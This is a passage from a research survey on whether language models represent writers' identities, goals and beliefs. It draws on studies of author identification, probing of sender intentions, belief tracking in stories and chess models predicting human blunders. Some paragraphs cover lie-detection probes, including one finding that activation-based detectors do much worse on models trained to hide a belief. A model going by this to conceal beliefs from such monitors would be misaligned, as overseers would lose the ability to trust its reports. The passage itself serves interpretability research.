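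Higuchi and colleagues found that such training can hurt performance when the context is too short to reveal the source. They gave the networks from their experiment with 32 artificial grammars the start of a sequence to complete. Given five tokens, networks trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, while those trained with all five labels never did. Given 25 tokens, both succeeded a little over 80% of the time, and networks trained with three labels reached 88%.

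Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the two factors in the prediction formula. Labels make it easier to learn p(next | text, z), how a given source z continues a text. But they make the network worse at estimating p(z | text), which source the text comes from, and prediction without a label depends on that estimate.

### Whether ordinary prediction uses the name

The results on author identification are strong evidence for grade 1. To pick one reviewer out of thousands, a model must have detailed information about how that person writes and what they work on. But Desai and colleagues asked for a name, and a model that can name an author on request may not use the author's identity when continuing a text.

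A base model may not recognize less familiar users during ordinary prediction. Fable 5.2 needed a lot of reasoning to recognize many of the users it barely knew, and a base model has only one forward pass to predict the next word of a comment. For very familiar users, extra reasoning made almost no difference, so the model might recognize them during ordinary prediction.

There is also a limit on how much a name can improve prediction. Let x₁, …, x_T be the tokens of a review and z its author. The expected savings in log loss from knowing z add up over the whole review:

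Σₜ I(xₜ; z | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = I(x₁, …, x_T; z) ≤ H(z)

The total cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the author, which is at most 11.7 bits for 3,342 possible reviewers. In a review of 500 tokens, that averages about 0.02 bits per token. As in the toy encyclopedia, the text soon provides most of the information that the author's identity would add. This limit applies to an ideal predictor that uses every clue in the text. A predictor that ignored differences between writers could lose far more, so training may strongly reinforce tracking those differences but do little to reinforce attaching a name to them.

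Desai and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, from name to text, which is closer to what a predictor does. They gave Opus 5.5 a username and a forum and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each one. For 45% of the 166 accounts that Opus 5.5 knew and had recognized from real comments, it named the target user from at least one imitation. It never did so for the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor had recognized. What the model knows about a writer can therefore affect the text it generates, at least when the prompt supplies the name. However, an imitation might be recognizable just because it mentions the user's favorite subject.

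*Language Models Model Us* proposes measuring a model's understanding of a person more directly, by how well it predicts what they say. The author later made this more precise by proposing to measure how far perplexity on a person's text falls as the model sees more of that person's other writing, averaged over many people and texts. To separate the writer from the topic, we could compare this with the fall after the model reads the same amount of someone else's writing on the same subjects. A clearly larger fall with the person's own writing would show that the model uses information about the writer in ordinary prediction, whether or not it could name them.

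### Predicting a known person's opinions

Lower perplexity could still come from style alone. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, tested opinions separately from style, using 500 users of the technology forum Hacker News. They gave a model a user's earlier comments and a new discussion the user had joined, and asked it to pick the user's position from a list. The lists had about six positions on average, so random guessing would be right roughly 17% of the time. Three language models scored between 24% and 28%.

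The models were better at listing plausible opinions than at assigning them to the right person. When Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for four candidate answers, the user's real position was among them 73% of the time. But the model chose that position in only 35% of those cases, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on users' real comments and positions lowered its average loss on new examples from 4.35 to 2.51 per token, but its accuracy on positions dropped from 28% to 20%, partly because it more often failed to give a usable answer. A model can therefore get better at predicting a group's comments while getting worse at predicting its members' opinions.

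The researchers' best method, which compared a user's past comments with each possible position, reached 28.0%. When they used another person's comments for this comparison, accuracy was still 25.7%, and the difference was not statistically conclusive. (Another part of the method still had the right user's history.)

A model can also predict a person's answers fairly well from what people of a certain kind usually think. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models with rich data about each person had an average accuracy of 0.748, and models with only the person's demographics had 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), a model had to guess whether a person would agree with a statement. On religion, its accuracy was 50% with no information, 63% with demographics, 62% with some of the person's other beliefs and 66% with both.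 On entertainment, none of this information helped much.

Average error can hide the problem, because if most people score near the middle of a personality scale, a model that predicts the middle for everyone will rarely be far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often stayed close to such general expectations when they estimated people's personalities from their writing, though GPT-4 did better on some traits.

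Interviews have given better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who gave models interviews with people and had the models answer questions from a large American social survey on those people's behalf. These models scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for models given only demographics, after adjusting for how consistently people repeat their own answers. The interview-based models scored 0.66 on economic games. An interview may cover some of the same matters as the survey, however, so the survey questions may not be entirely new.

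*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used language models to predict individual members' votes. Its results fit earlier research that found national party to be the main influence on how members vote. A model that knows a politician's party can often predict their vote without representing anything specific to that person.

A test with US Supreme Court justices comes closer to grade 2. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten models how justices had answered the main legal question in 110 cases. They withheld each justice's name and supplied a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, which language models had compiled from the justice's earlier opinions. The profile had 14 scales, such as whether to follow a law's text or its purpose. Every case included one majority opinion and one dissent with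 opposite answers, so a model without the profile would be right exactly half the time.

With the profile, the models averaged 62% accuracy, and the best reached 71%. Without it, they gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, probably because they remembered how the case had ended. The profile raised their accuracy on dissenting justices from 9% to 41% but lowered it on the majority from 91% to 83%. Most of the overall gain remained when the researchers removed the scale closest to political ideology.

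The models' answers depended on what a justice believed about the law, at least when the prompt stated those beliefs. But a model might also have identified a justice from the profile and repeated a memorized vote. Zheng and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar cases and profiles with altered beliefs, so that a memorized vote would not help.

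## Representing what a sender wants and what a character believes

In the test with Supreme Court justices, the prompt stated what each justice believed. To show grade 2 without such help, researchers have to find a belief or goal that the network inferred and show that the network's predictions depend on it. The evidence for this is strongest for characters in short stories, weaker for people who send a model a message, and weakest for writers who don't believe what they write.

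### The sentiment neuron

The oldest of these results is the sentiment neuron, the single unit described earlier that tracked whether a review was favorable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found that this unit held nearly all of the network's information about sentiment. On film reviews, a classifier that used all 4,096 units was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than one that used this unit alone.

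Andreas's reading of the unit as the reviewer's intention fits poorly with Radford and colleagues' description of it as a running estimate of "local sentiment" that changes as the network processes a review. Someone who recommends a hammock but complains about the delivery has the same purpose throughout, so a unit that represented this purpose should stay positive during the complaint. Radford and colleagues also found that their method had less of an advantage on whole documents than on sentences, probably because the network gave more weight to the last few sentences.

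Some of the negative reviews that the network wrote with the unit held at its lowest value still contained praise. One called a product a great little item and then complained that it was hard to attach to a crib. A real reviewer might write this too, so we can't tell from the samples whether the unit represents a purpose or a tone. Ironic reviews could be used to test this, since they use warm words for an unfriendly purpose. Without such a test, it is safer to say that the unit tracks a property of the text that usually reveals the reviewer's attitude.

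### People who want praise and people who want criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied a goal that is easier to separate from tone. In each pair of messages, two people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and end with identical words. Just before that ending, one says that they rarely show their work but are proud of this piece, while the other asks for blunt criticism before publishing. Kwon combined eight phrasings of each wish with 60 objects and ran 120 messages through the assistant model Qwen2.5-3B. Kwon then used a probe to predict, from the activations just before the reply, whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism.

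Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth, to keep it from relying on particular phrases. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a message and not their order, scored 48% on this test, no better than guessing. The probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. It also scored 99% on the base models of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a network can learn to represent this difference from prediction alone.

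A bag-of-words classifier is a weak baseline, however, because it treats "flaws" and "mistakes" as unrelated words, whereas a network's activations encode such similarities. The probe might therefore recognize a request for criticism phrased in new words even if the activations contain no information about the sender's goal beyond the request itself.

In Kwon's harder test, the sender doesn't say what they want. They mention either that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want appreciation, or that it will go into their portfolio, which suggests they want scrutiny. The probe scored between 87% and 95% on six models, compared with 65% for bag-of-words.

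Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probes might have been detecting only warmth. When Kwon varied warmth and the implied wish separately, a probe trained on the warm messages still detected the wish in neutral ones, with 83% accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B (guessing would give 50%). The probes therefore detect more than warmth, although the evidence from Llama is fairly weak.

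A model can represent a sender's wish without acting on it. When senders wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B respected that wish in 65% of its replies and gave unrequested feedback in the rest. Kwon then steered the model's activations along a direction associated with wanting recognition. The share of replies that respected the wish rose to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. An explicit instruction in the prompt had about the same effect, raising the share to 93%. The table shows the results for all six models.

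| Model | Wish for recognition respected, normally | With steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The steering results are harder to interpret than the probing results. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B was most accurate at layer 24, but steering there had almost no effect. Kwon tried many layers before finding that layer 30 worked, and also had to calculate the direction differently. The direction that changes the replies is related but not identical to the one the probe reads best. For four of the six models, Kwon also chose the layer using the same messages he used to measure the effect.

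The effect was also not much larger than chance could produce. Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B on 24 messages. The model offered feedback in 3 replies when steered toward the wish for recognition and in 17 when steered toward the wish for criticism, a difference of 14. The largest difference among 48 random directions of the same size was 13.

Steering toward recognition also affected senders who had asked for criticism. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of these senders who received any feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. Steering could have done this by replacing one represented wish with the other, or merely by suppressing criticism. Kwon argues against the second explanation because the steering direction was nearly perpendicular to a direction fitted to whether a reply contains feedback (their cosine was about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).

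If the model represents a wish for recognition, steering should also make it ask how long the birdhouse took or what inspired it. Kwon counted only offers of feedback, and more varied effects would be better evidence. A second contrast, between people who want support with a difficulty and people who want help solving it, gave a weaker result. Probes could identify which of the two people wanted with 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 57% for bag-of-words, but steering changed the replies no more than random directions did.

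Kwon wrote all the messages alone, and each test involves only two possible wishes. The probing results are still good evidence that models represent a simple goal of the person writing to them. The steering results make it plausible that some assistants' replies depend on that goal, which would be a modest case of grade 2.

There is no evidence yet of such a dependence in base models, because the steering experiments used only assistants. They also measured the assistant's reply, whereas a model that predicts writers should use the sender's goal to predict the sender's own words. We could test this by having a base model continue the message. For example, the person who wants criticism might go on to ask whether the roof looks straight.

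### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a network gets from the text of a very simple story to a statement about what a character believes. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The right answer to what Bob believes the bottle contains is "beer". The right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown", or "coffee" if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

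The researchers call the mechanism they found a lookback, because information at a later position in the text directs attention back to a matching label at an earlier one. For the question about Bob's bottle, it works like this:

1. The network labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
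2. At the word "beer", the network stores the labels of the character and container that belong with it, along with the label "first drink". This binds Bob, the bottle and the beer together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the network copies their labels to the final position, where it will produce the answer. Attention matches them with the labels stored at "beer" and retrieves "first drink", but not yet the word itself.
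4. The network uses "first drink" to find the word "beer" and copies it to the final position.

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran a model on two stories and copied activations from one run into the other. Suppose the question is what Carla believes her cup contains. In the original story, the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink.

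The effect of copying the activations at the final position depended on the layer. When the researchers copied them after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer to the original story changed to "tea" in all 80 cases. By then, the activations contain the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this, because at those layers the activations should contain only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the network simply carried the answer forward, copying at those layers would also have produced "tea".

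Another lookback handles who can see whom. The network creates a label for the sentence that says Bob can observe Carla and later uses it to bring information about Carla into its answer about Bob. The researchers took stories in which a character could not see the other and replaced some activations with those from stories in which the character could. Replacing the activations of the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23, or those of the question and answer after layer 31, changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when they replaced both sets. This fits a lookup that needs matching labels at both ends. The researchers are less certain what information it retrieves, but think it is probably Carla's order label.

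They found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three models are assistants that answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, and the experiments used only stories about which they answered correctly. The prompt also explained that a character forms a belief only by acting or observing, and told the model when to answer "unknown".

The base model of Qwen2.5-14B answered 87% of questions correctly when the story didn't say who could see whom, but only 43% when it did. The assistant version scored 96% and 91%. Training on prediction may therefore be enough to link a person to a drink, but not to apply the rules about observation reliably, at least in a model of this size.

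It is also unclear how much of the mechanism is about belief. Without the visibility sentence, Bob believes the bottle holds what he put in it, so a network could answer by tracking who did what. The visibility experiments are better evidence because the drinks and actions stay the same and only Bob's access to them changes. Even in those experiments, a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so they don't test false beliefs. Preliminary experiments with another set of stories, which includes false beliefs, found signs of the same mechanism.

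This is the strongest result for grade 2, because the researchers identified the representation of what a character knows and changed the network's answer by altering that representation. It isn't grade 3, because the network retrieves the beer using the order in which the story mentions things, whereas Bob knows about it because he poured it.

### Writers who don't believe what they write

Bob's beliefs follow from the text, but the beliefs of the story's writer do not. The writer knows what is in both containers, just as the author of the Linda and David story knows more than Linda. A writer may also write things they don't believe. Suppose the man who sent the restaurant letter can add correctly and wrote £51 hoping to get £20 back. If his letter so far is the same as an honest man's, the predictor cannot tell them apart until something gives him away, for example if he avoids mentioning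 the receipt.

Training does reward a predictor for noticing that a text is unreliable. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, demonstrate this with artificial texts that state two facts each, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the first answer is wrong, the predictor should no longer expect the second to be right. When there are very many possible answers, using this information saves

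H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second answer. That is one bit if half the texts are correct and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even with 99% correct texts, a small transformer learned to separate true texts from false ones, though long after it had memorized the facts.

Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, was similarly sensitive. In a test about which languages people speak, it assigned the right answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Steering its activations toward truth tended to raise that probability again.

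A profile is enough to explain these results, because the predictor only has to represent that the source is unreliable, not whether the writer is lying, joking or misinformed. The false answers in the artificial texts are random, so there is no consistent false belief to represent.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied speakers who are sincere but mistaken. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they collected false statements the person would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether, and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They then applied a probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones.

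When the model played a character, the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have accepted rose relative to its scores for falsehoods the character would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters. But most of the accepted falsehoods still scored closer to false statements than to true ones. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, training the model on a character's answers raised the score of accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43.

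The network also kept the character's opinion largely separate from the truth. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to tell accepted falsehoods from rejected ones, and the cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003. The models' behavior fits this separation. When someone challenged the claims, the models trained on a character's answers defended true statements 65% of the time but the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time, often retracting them while staying in character. (A more intensive method of training a character raised the second figure to 62%.)

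This is evidence that a network can distinguish what a character would assert from what is true. It is less clear whether the second probe reads the character's beliefs, since it might partly detect ideas that sound old-fashioned. These characters also say what they believe, so the experiment can't separate belief from assertion.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt says that a character, Nora, privately believes 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. The researchers checked whether existing probes for truth or lying rated correct answers above incorrect ones. Four probes did so in at least 99% of comparisons. Four others did so in only 62% to 79%, perhaps because Nora's belief skewed their ratings. A ninth always rated the incorrect answers higher, but it gave reversed results in other tests too.

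Most of these probes failed when the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the incorrect one followed it, so they had apparently learned to detect compliance as well as truth. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that separate the two. It rated true answers above false ones in 98% of comparisons, even when the model had been prompted to play someone like a flat-earther. The activations therefore retain what the assistant would normally treat as true, even while it plays a character who disagrees. But the researchers probed only for truth, so their results don't show whether the network represents Nora's belief separately from what she says.

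Detecting a lie is harder when no prompt asks for one. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief, after verifying from the models' written reasoning that they held it. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on lies that a prompt had requested. The study also tested detection of the models' own lies, whereas a predictor would have to recognize a lie in someone else's text.

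Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, study a case closer to that of a writer whose words and beliefs differ. They asked 12 models about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but the sentence sounds absurd because someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. The absurdity disappears if a pupil named Robin reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment.

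Presenting the sentence as a reading exercise instead of an assertion made the models more likely to answer that it made sense, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the increases were 6 and 15 points, respectively.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether this judgment comes from reasoning about the speaker's beliefs. They asked the models what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situation she must be in if she says a given sentence. The models gave inconsistent answers. They predicted that if Robin has evidence of rain but believes it is dry, she would say only that it isn't raining, but they also answered that the paradoxical sentence could come from someone in that situation. Their written reasoning often named the philosopher G. E. Moore, who described the paradox, and applied a rule about it. They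 may therefore have learned which sentences philosophers consider absurd without working out what Robin believes. The study examined only what the models wrote, so the models could still represent her belief internally.

None of these experiments tests irony or uses texts by real people who lied, so Grade 2 remains unproven for writers whose beliefs differ from what they write. A direct test could have volunteers write complaints about bills they believe are wrong and bills they know are right. If a base model represents the writer's belief separately from the claim, researchers should be able to edit the belief in the model's activations without changing the amount claimed in the letter. For example, the model might still write a demand for £20 back but leave out the invitation to the manager to check the receipt.

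## Predicting the mistakes of weak chess players

Unlike most texts, records of chess games come with a measure of how well their writers reason. The website Lichess publishes its users' games with the players' Elo ratings, which run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the strongest professionals. When two players are 200 points apart, the stronger one wins about 75% of the time. The players write the record by making moves, so a network that predicts the next move is predicting what a person of known skill will write.

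We can also measure how bad a move is. Chess engines, which are programs that play far better than any person, evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, use a formula from Lichess that converts an advantage of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

They call a move a blunder if it lowers this chance by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. In an even position, losing 110 centipawns lowers the chance from 50% to 40%, which is about the threshold. For a player who is already five pawns ahead, the same loss lowers the chance by less than 6 points.

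Training on people's games rewards a network for predicting a blunder where the player blundered. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that the usual ways of weakening a strong engine don't reproduce the play of any particular human level, and introduced Maia, a model that learns from people's moves instead. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) report in *Maia-2* that Maia's successor predicted 52% of the moves of players rated up to 1600, while the engine Stockfish, at three different settings, matched only 36% to 37% of them.

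Suppose a player rated 1100 doesn't notice that a bishop is attacking her queen, and she advances a pawn. A grade 1 predictor represents her rating and the fact that such players make many pawn moves. A grade 2 predictor represents her belief that the queen is safe. A grade 3 predictor searches for a move the way she does, so its search also misses the attack. An independent solver detects the attack, computes that the queen should move, and then lowers the probability of that move because players like her often miss such threats.

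### Inferring skill from the moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million Lichess games. The models learned only to predict the next character in strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model still made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe on its activations identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy.

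Karvonen then trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. It was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on a network with random weights was off by only 215. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even a poor guess was usually close. Karvonen therefore trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It classified 90.5% of them correctly in the larger model and 88.6% in the smaller one, about 20 percentage points more than in random networks of the same sizes (69.3% and 70.2%).

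Karvonen tested whether the models used this information by steering them with a "skill vector", the difference between a model's average activations on 2,000 games by strong players and on 2,000 by weak ones. The table shows the win rates against Stockfish's lowest level, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
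| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games that began with random moves as weak players' games, which suggests that the models played badly because they were predicting how weak players would continue. Adding the skill vector restored much of the models' strength without further training, so they had abilities that they didn't use when the text seemed to come from a weak player.

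This is good evidence for grade 1, since the models inferred a fact about the writers and their predictions depended on it. It is weaker evidence that they predicted weak players' mistakes. Karvonen measured wins, and a model can lose games by making moves no weak player would make. The steered models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, so steering had not simply broken them. But only a comparison with weak players' moves could show that the models made the same kinds of mistakes.

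Probes for the board worked best in the middle or later layers, while probes for skill worked best in the last. Karvonen suggests that the models work out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that the estimate affects the choice among those moves only near the end of the network. If so, the models would be solving the position without regard to the player and then adjusting for the player's skill, but the probes alone can't confirm this.

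### One position at eleven ratings

Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million Lichess games and gave it both players' ratings as inputs, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Because Maia-2 receives the ratings directly, it can't show that a predictor infers skill from a text, as Karvonen's models did. But researchers can change only the player's rating, keep the position the same, and compare the model's internal computations.

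It processes a position in three stages:

1. A convolutional network, a type designed for grids such as images, extracts features of the board. It never receives the ratings.
2. Two transformer blocks combine these features. The ratings enter here, by changing which features the attention components look for.
3. An output layer turns the result into a score for each move. It is the same layer at every rating.

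In about 22% of positions, Maia-2 predicts a weaker move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions of this kind in which the prediction at the lowest rating was a blunder. They considered whether a low rating causes the network to represent less of what matters in the position, or to represent the same things but use them differently.

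To decide between the two, they defined 172 concepts, each a yes-or-no fact that a program can compute from the board. Most concern a single square, such as whether the player has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. Others include forks (attacks on two pieces at once), pins and danger to the king. In 93.6% of the positions, at least one concept required a response that the high-rated prediction made and the low-rated one did not.

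Linear probes identified the concepts with an average accuracy of 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across the 11 ratings was about 0.6 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest, so the network stored the concepts in much the same form at both ratings.

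At a rating of 1100, Maia-2 predicts that the player will leave her queen to be taken, although its activations still encode the attack. The network's design makes this less surprising. The first stage computes features of the board without using the rating, and each transformer block adds to the activations it receives. The blocks would have to obscure the attack to make it unreadable, and nothing in training obviously pushes them to do that.

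Tang and colleagues had also found that, after the transformer blocks, probes recovered Stockfish's evaluation of the whole position better at higher ratings. Probes for simple facts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, did equally well at all ratings. So a low rating may weaken the network's evaluation of the whole position while leaving the facts about individual pieces intact. Some weak players may likewise see what each piece attacks but misjudge who is winning.

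### Recovering the best move

If the network retains the information needed to find a better move, a small change should be enough to make it choose that move. Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which contains 8.2% of its parameters, to choose the best move at every rating. This left the activations in the rest of the network unchanged.

They also tried steering. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then amplified up to 20 of the features most closely associated with a concept, such as a threat to a particular square. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features. The table shows how often Maia-2 predicted the best move in positions it had not seen during training or tuning.

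| Stated rating | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The researchers selected positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating, below 1100, and finds the best move at its highest. The 14.4% in the first row must therefore come entirely from the rating category just above the lowest.

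Retraining the output layer closed most of the gap between low and high ratings. It also cut the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0% at ratings where Maia-2 had been choosing a weaker move. The new layer might have succeeded by learning special rules for low-rated activations, so Jiao and colleagues also trained it on activations from the highest rating alone. It still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest rating band. Whatever the layer relied on must therefore have been present in nearly the same form at the lowest and highest ratings.

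Steering recovered less but comes closer to testing what the original network does, because it doesn't change the output layer. It changed the accuracy of the concept probes by less than one percentage point on average. Apparently the network already had the information that a piece was in danger, and steering only gave that information more influence on the move.

Both methods gave Maia-2 a hint about which concept mattered, though. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using only positions in which the best move dealt with that concept, and tested it on positions of the same kind. A layer trained on threats to e4 could learn to rescue whatever piece is standing there. On other concepts, the layers did worse than the original layer in every band except the lowest. Jiao and colleagues conclude that retraining brought out specific knowledge and did not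 simply produce a stronger player. But the same result suggests that each layer worked partly because the test positions had already been selected for its concept. Amplifying the features for one concept gives a similar hint.

A coach who tells a weak player to look at her queen is also giving a hint. If she then finds the right move at once, that doesn't show she was already aware of the threat. Training a single output layer on all 71 concepts together would remove much of the hint and better test whether the low-rated activations show which threat needs an answer.

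Even that would show only what someone can recover from the activations. Jiao and colleagues point out that the original output layer doesn't receive the rating, so the transformer blocks must already have changed something that leads that layer to choose the blunder. Retraining compensates for this change but doesn't identify it.

### Threats the player overlooks

These results count against grade 3 for the player who never notices the bishop, because the network's activations don't have the gap that her reasoning has. Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting errors and being prone to them fits this case well.

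Evidence that Maia-2 represents the attack on the queen isn't decisive, because the representation might not affect its prediction. If Maia-2 predicts the pawn move without using it, the steps that lead to the move could still resemble the player's. But if it predicts the pawn move because players rated 1100 often overlook this kind of attack, it is solving the position independently and adjusting the answer.

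Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by deleting the threat from the activations at a low rating. The prediction should change if the model is an independent solver, because it then depends on the threat, but stay the same if the model is emulating someone who overlooked the threat. The steering experiments only made threats more prominent, so they show that threats can influence the predicted move, but not whether they normally do.

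What weak players see also matters. Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 24 novices as they looked for the best move in eight simple problems. The experts found it 93% of the time and the novices 52%. Experts spent more time on the part of the board that mattered from their first look at each region, while novices did so only later. The analysis covered only problems that the player solved, so it doesn't show where novices looked before they made a mistake.

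Players probably blunder sometimes because they miss a threat and sometimes because they see it but respond badly. A network that represents the threat and still predicts a blunder differs from a player who missed the threat, but might match one who saw it. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need a record of what the players were thinking, and Lichess has only their moves.

Another complication is that a rating describes a group of people. Tang and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which one move is checkmate. With the rating set to 1100, Maia-2 gave the checkmate a probability of 22%, lower than that of another move. At 1900, the probability of the checkmate rose to 45%. If those figures are accurate, about one player in five at 1100 would find the checkmate. When one of them does, Maia-2's loss is 2.2 bits. A predictor that couldn't detect the checkmate and treated it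 as one of 30 equally likely moves would lose 4.9 bits.

Training therefore rewards Maia-2 for recognizing the checkmate even at low ratings, because some low-rated players find it. This would be true even if Maia-2 emulated every type of player perfectly and averaged the results. A fairer test of grade 3 would use a model of one person who reliably overlooks a certain kind of threat. That may be feasible, since *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that improved predictions for individual players by training further on their games.

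### Knowing the answer without imitating anyone

Networks can also fail to use what they represent when they aren't predicting a weak player. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that learns from games against itself. They found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favored the winning move but its final output chose another, usually a quieter one. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line. When the researchers steered it away from its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

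Language models can have a similar problem. In an experiment from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It always answered "yes" and so was right half the time, although its internal scores contained information about which conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 82%, mainly by moving the threshold between "yes" and "no".

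A gap between what a network represents and what it outputs is therefore not evidence that it is modeling a writer. The evidence in Maia-2 is that this gap widens as the stated rating falls. The experimenter supplies the rating, so this requires only grade 1 modeling. The probes tested only for facts about the board, so their results don't show whether Maia-2 also represents the player's mistaken belief that her queen is safe.

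### Looking several moves ahead

The 172 concepts also describe only the current position, while many mistakes come from failing to foresee what will happen two or three moves later. Jiao and colleagues left planning and search for future work. At low ratings, Maia-2 could retain every fact about the current position and still look fewer moves ahead, as a weak player might. It is also much simpler than a modern language model, with only two transformer blocks after the convolutional stage, so its way of adapting to the rating may not carry over.

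*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one possible sequence of moves. Similar experiments at several ratings could show whether a model of human players also looks ahead, and whether a lower rating shortens the sequences it considers.

The newer Maia-3 offers some indirect evidence. Monroe and colleagues report that its largest version predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same positions. Maia-3 has no separate stage that processes the board without the rating, so the rating can affect its computation from the start. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied a smaller, eight-layer version. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn,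 measured how much the score of a move changed, and averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by its effect.

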